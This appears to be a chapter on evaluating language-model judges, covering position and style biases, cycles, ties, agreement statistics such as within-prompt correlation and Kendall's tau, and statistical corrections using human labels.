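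A judge can favor each position equally often and still change many of its verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped. If it always picks whichever response comes first in 15 of 100 pairs, and whichever comes second in another 15, the two positions win equally often, but 30 verdicts depend on the order. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no overall preference for either position in the audit, but swapping the responses changed its verdict on a quarter of the hard pairs in SAGE.

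Position bias doesn't always favour the first response. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order affected the verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position both times in 794 of 908 such cases and the first position both times in one. GPT-4o mini also favoured the second position, in 273 of 329 cases.

The same judge can favour the first response on one task and the second on another. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six judges compare 200 school texts for ease of understanding and 200 student essays for quality. When GPT-5.4 mini's verdict depended on the order of the texts, it favoured the first in 97% of cases on the school texts and the second in 97% of cases on the essays. A correction measured on one task could therefore make the results worse on another.

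Presentation order affects close pairs the most. On the school texts, GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text in both orders for 96% of the pairs that teachers' ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that these reversals do little harm when the aim is to rank many texts, because confusing two near-equals hardly affects the ranking. In their data, the accuracy of a judge's ranking correlated at 0.90 with its consistency on distant pairs, but at only 0.25 with its consistency on close pairs. The reversals still matter when the aim is to choose between two close responses.

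### Length, tone and other distracting features

Swapping the order of the two responses cannot remove a judge model's bias toward a particular length or tone, because a response keeps its length and tone in either position. A judge that always picks the longer response will pick the same one in both orders, so it passes the swap check.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how easily such features change a verdict. They used four open judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion. Each judge first compared pairs of responses to MT-Bench questions, in both orders, and scored the same responses separately from 1 to 7. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the response that the judge had liked less, adding one of three features:

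- assertiveness, meaning a confident and authoritative tone
- prolixity, meaning denser and more elaborate language
- sycophancy, meaning exceptional politeness and a wish to please.

The researchers instructed o3-mini to keep the facts and figures, including any mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten response. Head-to-head preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and preferences based on scores in about 9%. The rates hardly differed between the three features or between small and large judges. An assertive version of egg answer B might read, "Up to a week, without question, in the shell or peeled." It still lacks the two-hour rule but could now beat A.

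Some flips may not be mistakes. The researchers compared each new verdict with the judge's earlier one, not with a correct answer, and a confident tone can be a merit in some of MT-Bench's writing tasks. They also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so other changes that o3-mini made to the wording may have caused some flips. Neither problem easily explains why the same rewrites affected comparisons and scores so differently.

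Comparing two responses can be more or less accurate than scoring them, depending on whether the worse response looks attractive. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and 319 adversarial pairs from the LLMBar dataset. In each adversarial pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't but looks polished. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each of four OpenAI judges, released in 2023 and 2024, agreed with the human label.

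| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scores | Ordinary pairs, comparison | Adversarial pairs, scores | Adversarial pairs, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6 | 60.7 | 52.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.2 | 78.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 |

On the ordinary pairs, every judge was more accurate when comparing the two responses than when scoring them separately, but on the adversarial pairs every judge was less accurate. GPT-3.5 picked the worse response in more than half of the adversarial comparisons, so the polish misled it. For GPT-4o, the strongest judge, comparison lowered accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points, or six pairs. Newer models may lose less, at least on traps of this kind.

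Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers computed the scores. On MT-Bench they used the printed scores, which can tie. On LLMBar they averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which almost eliminates ties. Using the same averaging on MT-Bench might have narrowed the gap on its ordinary pairs.

Jeong and colleagues read 100 explanations that led judge models to wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs, and 64 of them correctly described what was wrong with the worse response. Asking for an explanation before the verdict lowered the accuracy of all four judges in the table. Having the judge analyse each response separately, then compare the two with those analyses in the prompt, worked better. This raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o mini, but GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly.

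### When both answers are right or both are wrong

If a judge's only task is to pick the correct answer, it has no valid reason to prefer either of two correct ones. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested judges on five benchmarks with known answers, such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Without seeing the known answers, the judges compared two answers and picked the one they were more confident was correct. In almost 58% of comparisons, both answers were correct.

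Repetition after the final answer swayed the judges. Some models, after answering, repeat their last sentence or write out the question and answer again. Remeli and Hardt tested the effect of this by adding three such repetitions to one answer in pairs from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. When both answers were right or both were wrong, OpenAI's o3 chose the first answer 65% of the time without added repetition, 29% of the time when the repetition was added to that answer, and 81% of the time when it was added to the other.

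The repetition counted against an answer, so this was not a preference for length. When only one answer was correct, the penalty was 7 points instead of 52, with a confidence interval from a 21-point penalty to a 6-point advantage. The repetition apparently mattered mainly when correctness could not decide between the answers.

A cue that is irrelevant to whether a particular answer is correct can still be linked to the accuracy of the model that wrote it. For example, models that repeated themselves also tended to be less accurate. When Remeli and Hardt ranked models using only pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, they ordered 84% of model pairs correctly, compared with about 90% when they used all the comparisons. Verdicts on such pairs can help to rank models over thousands of questions, but they don't show that one of two correct answers is more correct.

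### Stability and sensitivity

Coarse scores may have a low flip rate under distraction only because they seldom change at all. A judge that gave every response a 4 would never flip, but it would be useless for telling responses apart.

The rounding rule given earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose a real flaw lowers a judge's assessment of a response by 0.5 points and a confident tone raises it by 0.3. If the judge scores in steps of one point, the flaw changes the printed score 50% of the time and the tone changes it 30% of the time. With steps of two points, these rates fall to 25% and 15%. The larger steps halve how often tone changes the score, but they also halve how often the flaw does, so the ratio between the two rates stays the same.

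Some of Tripathi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They also built pairs in which both responses followed every formatting instruction in the prompt. The judges gave both responses the same score in 85 to 93% of these pairs, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of head-to-head comparisons. Equal scores were correct for these pairs, though a judge that gave every response the same score would have been right 100% of the time. The paper describes probability-weighted scores, which would almost never be exactly equal, so the count of ties presumably uses rounded or printed scores and may miss small preferences.

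Other results count against it. Tripathi and colleagues also tested both methods on pairs in which one response followed all three formatting instructions and the other broke one, two or three. Without added features, both could identify the better response, especially when the other broke several instructions. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, mostly where it broke only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of the scores hardly changed. The scores therefore reflected real faults and were largely unaffected by tone. The adversarial pairs in *The Comparative Trap* are further evidence, since scores did better on them even though the weighting left almost no ties.

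A judge can check for these faults without seeing another response. A missing list or keyword is easy to find if the prompt asks for it, but an omitted two-hour rule is harder to notice because the egg question doesn't mention one. Resisting distraction is less useful if the judge also misses that omission, and neither experiment tested omissions of that kind.

False information about a text can shift scores as well as head-to-head choices. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) tested Jev and Perplexity's Decider, the two classifiers from the essay study, and a similar one, Cloudflare's Clef Flash. They added false claims about who wrote a text or how earlier readers rated it. Attributing a text to a human instead of an AI shifted the probability of choosing it by up to 32 percentage points, but moved scores by at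 most 1.6% of the scale. Favourable reader ratings, however, raised Jev's helpfulness scores by 16.5% of the scale compared with unfavourable ones, and Perplexity's humour scores by 21.2%.

Swapping the reader endorsements changed Perplexity's choice between two jokes in 40.4% of pairs. Its choice changed in only 0.08% of unchanged repeats, so repeating the same request would not have revealed the influence of the endorsements.

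A fair test of a judge therefore needs at least two kinds of edit to the same response: one that changes only the style, and one that introduces a real flaw about as small as the differences between responses in actual use. In the eggs example, a developer could make B sound more confident without adding the rule, and separately remove the rule from A without changing its tone. The share of verdicts that change after the first edit measures how easily style distracts the judge, and the share that change correctly after the second measures its sensitivity to small flaws. The developer should compare scoring and head-to-head judgement on both measures.

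### Cycles

Head-to-head verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even when each verdict is stable. Single scores cannot produce a cycle, because if A scores above B and B above C, A also scores above C.

Cycles can arise without any error if a judge combines several criteria by counting wins. Say that three answers differ in completeness, brevity and clarity, and rank as follows:

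| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A | B | C |
| Brevity | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

If response A beats B on completeness and clarity, B beats C on completeness and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and clarity, a judge that picks the response with more wins will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The smaller judges that Pan and colleagues tested on conflicting criteria behaved much as if they were counting wins.

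Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A. They used AlpacaEval, a set of instructions on which a judge compares chatbots' responses, and chose four groups of three chatbots. They ran each comparison with the responses in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, cycles appeared on 4.0 to 8.5% of instructions, most often when all three chatbots were similarly good. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, they appeared on 21 to 23% of instructions in every group.

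A judge that picked winners at random, without ties, would produce a cycle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of winners in three comparisons are cycles. GPT-3.5 produced cycles at close to that rate. For more than 96% of instructions, changing the order of the responses changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons.

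GPT-4 Turbo sometimes preferred response A to B, B to C, and C to A, even when none of these preferences depended on the order of the responses, so position bias was not the only cause of such cycles. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but made inconsistent preferences more common, and so did allowing it to declare ties.

Cycles among responses mostly disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, and they found none among 20 chatbots. But smaller inconsistencies remained. When they ranked the chatbots by win rate against one fixed opponent, only 20% kept the same rank regardless of the opponent chosen. Comparing every chatbot with every other avoids this dependence.

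Brocai and Becker found almost no strict cycles in the school texts or the essays. In most of the inconsistencies they found, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These verdicts need not be contradictory. If the three texts have qualities of 4.6, 4.3 and 4.0, a judge that can only detect differences of at least half a point should give these verdicts. The method may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Brocai and Becker counted every reversal as a tie, whereas averaged probabilities nearly always favour one side slightly, and three such preferences can form a cycle.

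### When a tie is the right answer

Judges that can declare a tie often don't, even when two responses are equally good. Agrawal and Mamidi gave three classifiers, Clef, Jev and Perplexity, a "no preference" option. None chose it for any of the 53 pairs of chatbot responses where human preferences averaged out as neutral, and each chose it only once for the 49 pairs of summaries where human votes were evenly split. They chose it more often in the humour task. On the 187 pairs where most annotators had said neither text was funnier, Clef chose it 10% of the time, Jev 23% and Perplexity 47%. The tasks differ in other ways too, but this suggests that these models recognise pairs where most people have no preference more easily than pairs where people disagree.

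A verdict that reverses when the two responses swap order is poor evidence that they are equal. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, had four small open models choose which of two passages was more relevant to a search query, and recorded a tie whenever the two orders gave contradictory results. They recorded ties for 24 to 45% of pairs, although human assessors had graded the passages in every pair differently. Even when one passage was among the most relevant and the other was irrelevant, nearly a third of the pairs tied.

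When the models picked the same passage in both orders, they were right 85 to 93% of the time. In about 75% of the ties, the model's confidence was above 0.95 in both orders. This looks more like a strong effect of position, as in the egg example, than a judgement that the passages are equally relevant, which is how Yu and colleagues interpret the ties. A program that records reversals as ties should therefore keep them separate from ties that the judge declares.

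When people's votes are evenly split between two responses, they may all find the responses about equal, or half may clearly prefer A and half clearly prefer B. A tie describes the first case well. In the second, nobody thinks the responses are equal, so reporting the split is more informative.

The difficulty remains when people choose from a fixed list, because one person may find several answers reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They distinguish a forced choice, where a rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater marks every option that seems reasonable.

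Under the egg rubric, some readers might accept both "A is better" and "tie", depending on whether a complete answer needs the two-hour rule. If ten such people must choose one, perhaps seven pick A and three pick the tie. The majority label is then "A is better", and a judge that declares a tie counts as wrong, although all ten people would have accepted its answer. The same split could also come from seven people who would accept only A and three who would accept only a tie. The forced choices are identical in the two cases, but the response sets would differ. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot in general recover what people would have accepted, even if nobody makes a mistake.

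Forced choices can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. A judge and a person may find the same two options reasonable but choose different ones when they must pick one. Another judge may choose the same option as the person for unrelated reasons and appear better. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that selecting a judge by its agreement with forced choices gave a result that was, in the worst case, 31% worse than selecting it with response sets, which record every option a rater finds reasonable. The tasks were not limited to pairs of close responses.

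One remedy is to let raters indicate that more than one answer is reasonable. In the earlier version's simulations, one human rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

Conflicting criteria without weights, like those Pan and colleagues tested, can leave the choice between A and B open, but this does not make the two answers equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to A, such as removing its slight repetition, would put A ahead. But if the rubric doesn't specify how much brevity counts against safety, the choice stays open after that improvement, because A is still safer and B is still shorter.

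A developer can test the judge by repeating the comparison with the improved A. If the judge still declares a tie, it may be treating the criteria as unresolved, or it may not have detected the improvement. Comparing the improved A with the original A distinguishes these explanations, because the rubric does determine the winner of that comparison.

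## Agreement statistics and average scores

A more common way to test a judge is to compare its scores with reference labels over a whole dataset and report one figure, such as a correlation or the percentage of matching verdicts. That figure can be high even if the judge cannot distinguish the better of two close responses to the same prompt.

### Differences between prompts and within one prompt

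Suppose that two chatbots answer four prompts, and that experts and a judge score all eight responses from 1 to 5.

| Prompt | Experts, first response | Experts, second response | Judge, first response | Judge, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egg storage | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Cover letter | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Travel plan | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Tax question | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across the eight responses, the judge's scores correlate at 0.88 with the experts' scores. But the judge scores the better response higher on one prompt, lower on another and the same on the other two, so it is no better than chance at choosing between them. The correlation is high because both the judge and the experts give high scores to the answers about eggs and low scores to the answers about tax.

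Within-prompt agreement excludes these differences between prompts. It is the correlation between the experts' and the judge's scores after subtracting the prompt's average from each score. For the egg storage prompt, this leaves +0.5 and −0.5 for the experts and 0 for both of the judge's scores. Across all four prompts, the within-prompt correlation is exactly 0.

The overall correlation combines the two kinds of agreement:

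r = √(B₁ × B₂) × r(between) + √(W₁ × W₂) × r(within).

B₁ and B₂ are the shares of variance between prompts in the judge's and the experts' scores, W₁ and W₂ are the shares within prompts, and r(between) is the correlation of the prompt averages. In the table, 94% of the judge's variance and 83% of the experts' is between prompts, so agreement within prompts hardly affects the total.

### A benchmark of 5,000 prompts

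Landesberg measured both kinds of agreement for GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using the same Llama models and 0-to-100 scale as the audit of 7,000 pairs. Each prompt had four responses. The larger Llama model wrote one and the smaller model wrote three, two of them with identical instructions.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, agreement within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47.

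The within-prompt figure was the better guide to best-of-n selection. The response GPT-5 scored highest was the best of the four for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice, and selecting by its scores achieved 21.0% of the possible gain over random choice.

It is unclear how closely these labels match human preferences, because Landesberg describes them only as scores that came with the data. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used 4,961 Arena prompts and a similar set of Llama responses, with labels from GPT-5. If the same is true here, the benchmark measures agreement between models. It would then be strange for GPT-5 to match its own labels so poorly, so the figures are best read as an illustration of how far the two correlations can differ.

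**Easy pairs.** The data also included a deliberately bad response to each prompt, which the main benchmark left out. Adding these responses raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain from 21.0% to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at separating the other four responses. Among pairs it did not tie, GPT-5 correctly ordered 98.2% of those with a bad response but only 67.6% of those without one.

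*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed public data from *Causal Judge Evaluation*, in which GPT-4.1 nano scored responses from 0 to 1 and 61% of its scores were exactly 0.85. In 49 comparisons of responses to the same prompt, the judge tied 23 pairs and was right on 22 of the other 26 (84.6%). But 18 of those 22 correct verdicts involved a deliberately bad response. Of the 29 closer pairs, the judge tied 21 and was right on only four of the other eight.

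**Other judges.** Landesberg had five other models score the responses to 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

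GPT-5.2 did much better than the others, so direct scoring does not have to produce weak within-prompt agreement. But if the labels came from GPT-5, GPT-5.2 may have an advantage because the two models are closely related.

For all five judges, the share of the possible gain is within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. Landesberg shows that the two would be equal in an idealised case where quality and scores both follow a bell curve and never tie. In that case, if the within-prompt correlation is r, a response that scores s standard deviations above its prompt's average has an expected quality r × s standard deviations above average. Choosing the response with the highest score therefore gains r times as much as choosing the one with the highest quality.

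This rule can fail when ties are common. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all four responses from one model, as developers often do in best-of-n selection, and used GPT-5.2's scores as labels. GPT-4.1 mini's scores had a correlation with these labels of 0.70 overall and 0.29 within prompts. But it gave both responses the same score in 69.4% of pairs, and selecting by its scores achieved only 2.2% of the possible gain. The pilot is too small for a reliable estimate, but it shows that a judge can have a high overall correlation and still be of almost no benefit for selection.

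The overall and within-prompt correlations are closer when most of the variation lies within prompts. In a set of 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where each answer was either correct or incorrect, 70% of the variance in the labels lay within prompts. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

### How the treatment of ties changes the result

In the 5,000-prompt benchmark, GPT-5 was right on 67.6% of the pairs where neither its scores nor the labels tied. Counting ties as half right, which is what random tie-breaking achieves on average, lowers the figure to 55.2%, only slightly better than chance.

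The best-known agreement figure for judge models also leaves out ties. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. The table gives the results with and without ties, and the number of votes used to calculate each.

| Who is compared | Agreement with ties | Votes | Agreement without ties | Votes |
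|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comparing two responses, and an expert | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| GPT-4 scoring each response, and an expert | 60% | 1,280 | 85% | 739 |
| Two experts | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |

Two judges choosing at random would agree about 33% of the time when ties are counted and 50% when they are left out, so the two columns also have different baselines. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the votes for GPT-4's comparisons and 42% for its scores. In the remaining votes, both judges saw a clear difference between the responses, so these are likely to be the easier cases.

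GPT-4's comparisons agreed with an expert on about 886 votes when ties are included and about 730 when they are excluded. GPT-4 and the expert therefore agreed on about 156, or roughly a third, of the 484 votes where at least one of them declared a tie. Excluding ties also hides the difference between GPT-4's scores and its comparisons, which both reach 85% agreement without ties. With ties included, agreement is six percentage points lower for the scores than for the comparisons.

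The comparison between GPT-4 and the experts also needs care because a judge that usually follows the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, without being more accurate than a careful person. Suppose three experts vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so human agreement is 33%, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts, or 67%. When ties were included, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the experts 67% of the time and an individual expert did so 81% of the time, though the expert's own vote counted towards that majority.

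Excluding ties, agreement also rose with the difference in strength between the chatbots, from 70% for those of similar strength to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. Average agreement over all pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well GPT-4 would judge two chatbots of similar strength.

### Kendall's tau

The version of Kendall's measure given earlier, which leaves tied pairs out of the number it divides by, is called tau-b. Another version, tau-a, divides by the number of all pairs, N. If C is the number of pairs that the judge orders correctly and D the number it reverses,

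τa = (C − D) / N.

Kendall's tau-a and tau-b are equal when there are no ties. Otherwise, tau-b divides by a smaller number, which makes a judge with many ties look better than it does under tau-a.

Suppose the reference ranks three responses a, b, c from best to worst, and the judge accepts a and b but rejects c. The judge correctly places a and b above c, which gives two correctly ordered pairs, and it ties a with b. No pair is reversed, so tau-a is 2/3 = 0.67. The judge separates two pairs and the reference separates all three, so tau-b is 2 / √(2 × 3) = 0.82. A system that keeps one accepted response at random would pick the best response, a, only half the time.

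Tau-a suits selection better than tau-b because it treats a tie the way random tie-breaking does. Breaking a tie at random is equally likely to produce a correctly ordered pair or a reversed one, so a tied pair adds nothing to C − D on average. The choice between tau-a and tau-b can change which format looks best. With DeepSeek as the judge, the accept-or-reject format had the highest tau-b (0.548) but the lowest tau-a (0.222) of the five formats that Gondara and colleagues compared, and its top choices matched GPT-4's least often.

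But even tau-a does not measure how often a judge finds the best response. If another judge ranks the responses a, c, b, it orders two pairs correctly and reverses one, so both versions of tau are 0.33. This judge always picks the best response, a, but has a lower tau than the judge that picks a half the time. For best-of-n selection, it is safer to report how often the judge picks the best response and how much quality is lost when it does not.

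### What an average over many prompts can distinguish

Comparing two chatbots is easier than comparing two responses because random errors partly cancel out over many prompts. Suppose that a judge scores both chatbots' responses to 500 prompts, and that the gap between the two scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average gap is

0.8 / √500 = 0.036.

An average gap of 0.07 is 1.96 standard errors, which is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. As with repeated runs of one response, a true gap of this size has only an even chance of producing a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,020 prompts.

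The following results would produce such a gap:

| Result on a prompt | Number of prompts |
|---|---|
| First chatbot scores one point higher | 179 |
| Equal scores | 177 |
| Second chatbot scores one point higher | 144 |

The first chatbot scores slightly higher on average, but the second scores higher on 144 prompts. The average is therefore almost no help in choosing between the two responses to a particular prompt. It also cannot show whether the responses differ in quality on the 177 prompts where they tied.

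Giving both chatbots the same prompts makes the test more sensitive because differences between prompts, which inflate the overall correlation, cancel out. If each chatbot's scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.68, the gaps between their scores on each prompt have a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.68)) = 0.8. With 500 shared prompts, the standard error of the average gap is 0.8 / √500 = 0.036. If each chatbot answered 500 different prompts, the standard error would be √(2 / 500) = 0.063, and an average gap of 0.07 could not be distinguished from noise.

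Small tests can mislead even if every score is right. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gave a small model eight different instructions for sorting support tickets and checked its answers against known categories. In 43% of random draws of 20 tickets, the instruction that scored highest was not the best on all 120 tickets.

### Biases that more prompts do not remove

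Using more prompts or more runs does not remove a judge's bias. General leniency mostly leaves the gap between two chatbots' scores unchanged, but a bias that favours one of them, for example because its answers are longer, distorts the comparison.

Suppose the first chatbot is actually 0.05 points better, but the judge's bias toward long answers adds 0.12 to the second chatbot's average. The second chatbot then scores 0.07 higher. With 500 prompts, this wrong result is borderline significant. With 5,000 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.011, and the second chatbot leads by more than six standard errors.

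A judge model's scores can agree closely with human labels and still lead to false findings of a difference between groups. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases, compared groups with no real difference between them, and counted how often a standard test on the judge's scores found a difference. A sound test should find one 5% of the time. For scores from 1 to 5, the rate was highest when agreement with human scores was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level that researchers often describe as almost perfect. It returned to about 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, the rate fell as agreement rose, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

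Random errors in a judge's scores increase the standard error, which can hide a small bias. A judge with the same bias and fewer random errors agrees better with people, but its bias is easier to mistake for a real difference. The exact rates depend on the size of the biases in the simulation, so they do not give the risk for any particular judge.

Landesberg and Narayan repeated an evaluation 50 times and calculated ordinary 95% intervals from the raw judge scores. None of the 50 intervals contained the average of GPT-5's labels, which served as the true average. The intervals allowed for random variation between prompts but not for the systematic difference between the judge's scale and GPT-5's.

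Even when a judge model puts two systems in the right order, its scores may show a much larger or smaller difference than people see. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied decompilers, which turn compiled software back into source code that is hard to read. Asjad had Claude Sonnet 5 add clearer names and comments to this code. Claude Haiku 4.5 and one person then rated 20 pairs of raw and improved code from 1 to 5.

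| Rater | Raw code | Improved code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |
| Person | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |

The judge's score gap was 2.8 times the person's, although their rankings of the 40 pieces of code correlated at 0.77. Most of the excess came from the raw code, which the judge scored 1.7 points lower than the person did. Here the judge widened the gap instead of narrowing it, so no fixed rule converts a judge's gap into a human one.

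The evidence is weak because the human rater had no experience of reverse engineering and gave the same rating only 25% of the time when four pairs were repeated. The rater may also have been too generous to the raw code. But a correlation would not have revealed the disagreement between the rater and the judge model, whichever was more accurate.

Evaluators can report how often one chatbot beats the other, which avoids relying on the size of a gap in scores. In the table of 500 prompts above, the first chatbot's win rate is 53.5%, counting ties as half. Sood recommends this measure and proposes using a small labelled sample to turn each difference in scores into a probability of winning. A win rate is easier to interpret than a difference of 0.07 points, but it treats narrow and large wins alike and still needs the labelled sample to correct for bias.

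### Correcting averages with human labels

Human labels on a random sample of prompts can correct an average without anyone having to know what causes the judge's bias. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's average error on the labelled prompts and subtracts it from the average over all prompts:

corrected gap = judge's average gap − average of (judge's gap − human gap) on labelled prompts.

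In the example where the judge prefers long answers, its average gap over 5,000 prompts was −0.07, so the second chatbot was ahead. Suppose people score both responses to 100 of those prompts, and the judge's average gap on those 100 is 0.12 lower than theirs. The corrected gap is −0.07 + 0.12 = 0.05, which puts the first chatbot ahead.

The correction has its own random error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for yes-or-no verdicts, and the same reasoning applies to gaps. The variance of the corrected result is approximately

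(variance of the judge's gaps) / n + (variance of the judge's errors) / m,

where n is the number of prompts that the judge scores and m is the number that people label. If the judge's gaps have a standard deviation of 0.8 and its errors one of 0.69, the standard error is √(0.64 / 5,000 + 0.48 / 100) = 0.07. The 95% interval then runs from about −0.09 to 0.19. The correction has removed a confident wrong answer, but it has not established which chatbot is better.

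Only more human labels would lower the standard error much here. Having the judge score 50,000 prompts instead of 5,000 would lower it only from 0.070 to 0.069. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which adapts the method to search results, points out that each extra example scored by the judge lowers the variance without adding bias. The reduction soon becomes negligible, though, if the number of human labels stays the same.

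A refined version of the method gives the judge's scores less weight when they match the human labels poorly. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combined data are then worth:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m / N)).

N is the total number of prompts, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. For estimating the average gap between two chatbots, ρ is the correlation between the judge's gaps and the human gaps on the same prompts. Differences between prompts cancel out of those gaps, so ρ should be close to the within-prompt correlation, not the overall one.

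A judge's usefulness depends heavily on its within-prompt correlation. If 100 of 5,000 prompts are labelled, a judge with GPT-5.2's within-prompt correlation of 0.70 in Landesberg's test would make the 100 labels as informative as about 192 labels without a judge. With GPT-5's correlation of 0.27, they would be as informative as only 108, although its overall correlation of 0.47 suggests about 128. GPT-5's squared within-prompt correlation (ρ²) is 0.07. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and considers it not worth the trouble below 0.2.

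Distinguishing two close chatbots still takes many labels. The judge in the worked example has a ρ of about 0.63, or a ρ² of 0.4. Making a gap of 0.07 just detectable would take 500 labelled prompts without the judge and about 310 with it. Arawjo recommends at least 15 labels for each system, and preferably 30. That is enough for the method to work properly, but not to detect a gap this small.

The method also requires people to label a random sample of the prompts. When the two chatbots answer the same prompts, people have to score both responses to each prompt in the sample. Developers must not use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then make fewer errors on those prompts than on the rest, and the correction would be too small.

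Arawjo demonstrates the method on artificial data about feedback from an interview coach. A new set of writing rules improved the feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also made it shorter, and the simulated judge's bias toward longer feedback almost exactly cancelled the gain. In the raw scores, the new version was 0.08 points lower. With 15 human labels per version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The judge had looked reliable beforehand, with an agreement of 0.83. Because the data were built to make the two effects cancel, the example shows that the correction can recover a hidden difference, but it doesn't show how often such differences exist.

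Landesberg and Narayan learn a more detailed correction by fitting a curve that converts each judge score and the response's length into an expected label. With labels for 5% of the responses, their method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order, and about 95% of its intervals contained the true value. But one of their five systems was deliberately unhelpful, so four of the ten pairs were easy to order. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also suggests planning how many labels to collect for each type of response, which can narrow the interval without more labels overall.

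A correction learned on one chatbot may not work for another. Landesberg and Narayan learned their correction on responses from a standard model, and it worked for three similar systems. For an unhelpful system, the corrected scores were still 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore recommend checking a small labelled sample from every new system, and not reporting an average score for any system that fails.

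None of these methods helps the judge choose between egg answers A and B. A curve that depends only on the score leaves tied scores tied, just as subtracting a point did for the lenient judge. Landesberg confirmed this by fitting such curves for the five other judges. Overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain from selection fell by 0.3 percentage points. Adding response length to the correction broke many ties and raised that share by 2.6 points, but lowered accuracy on pairs with different scores by 3.7 points, because the response favored for its length was often not the better one.
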